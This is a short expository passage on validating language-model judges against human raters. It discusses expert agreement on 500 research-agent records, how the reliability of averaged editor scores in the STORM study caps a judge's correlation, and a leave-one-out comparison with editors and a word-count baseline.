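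A language model can match experts' consensus more often than the experts match each other without being the better judge. Ye and colleagues had two experts check 500 records of their system's searching and writing steps, collected to train other models. The experts agreed with each other on 89.5%, and another language model matched their consensus on 92.4%. But if the experts settled each disagreement in favour of one of them, their original verdicts matched the consensus on nearly 95% on average.

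Scores have a similar limit. A judge's correlation with an average of several people's scores cannot, except by luck, exceed the square root of that average's reliability. For organisation in the STORM study, the reliability of two editors' average was about 0.36 (assuming that the published alpha used the interval distance), so even a judge whose score for every article equalled the average of a thousand editors would have had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the study's scores. For verifiability the limit would be about 0.75. A low correlation may therefore be due to unreliable human scores, and tuning a judge to two editors' scores will partly teach it those editors' lapses.

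A fairer test evaluates the judge the same way as the editors. If five editors score the same articles, researchers can compare each editor with the average of the other four, then compare the judge and a simple word count with the same averages. To stand in for an editor, the judge would need to match those averages about as well as a typical editor does, and clearly better than the word count, on each criterion separately. The STORM study had two editors per article, so each editor could be compared with only one other person.
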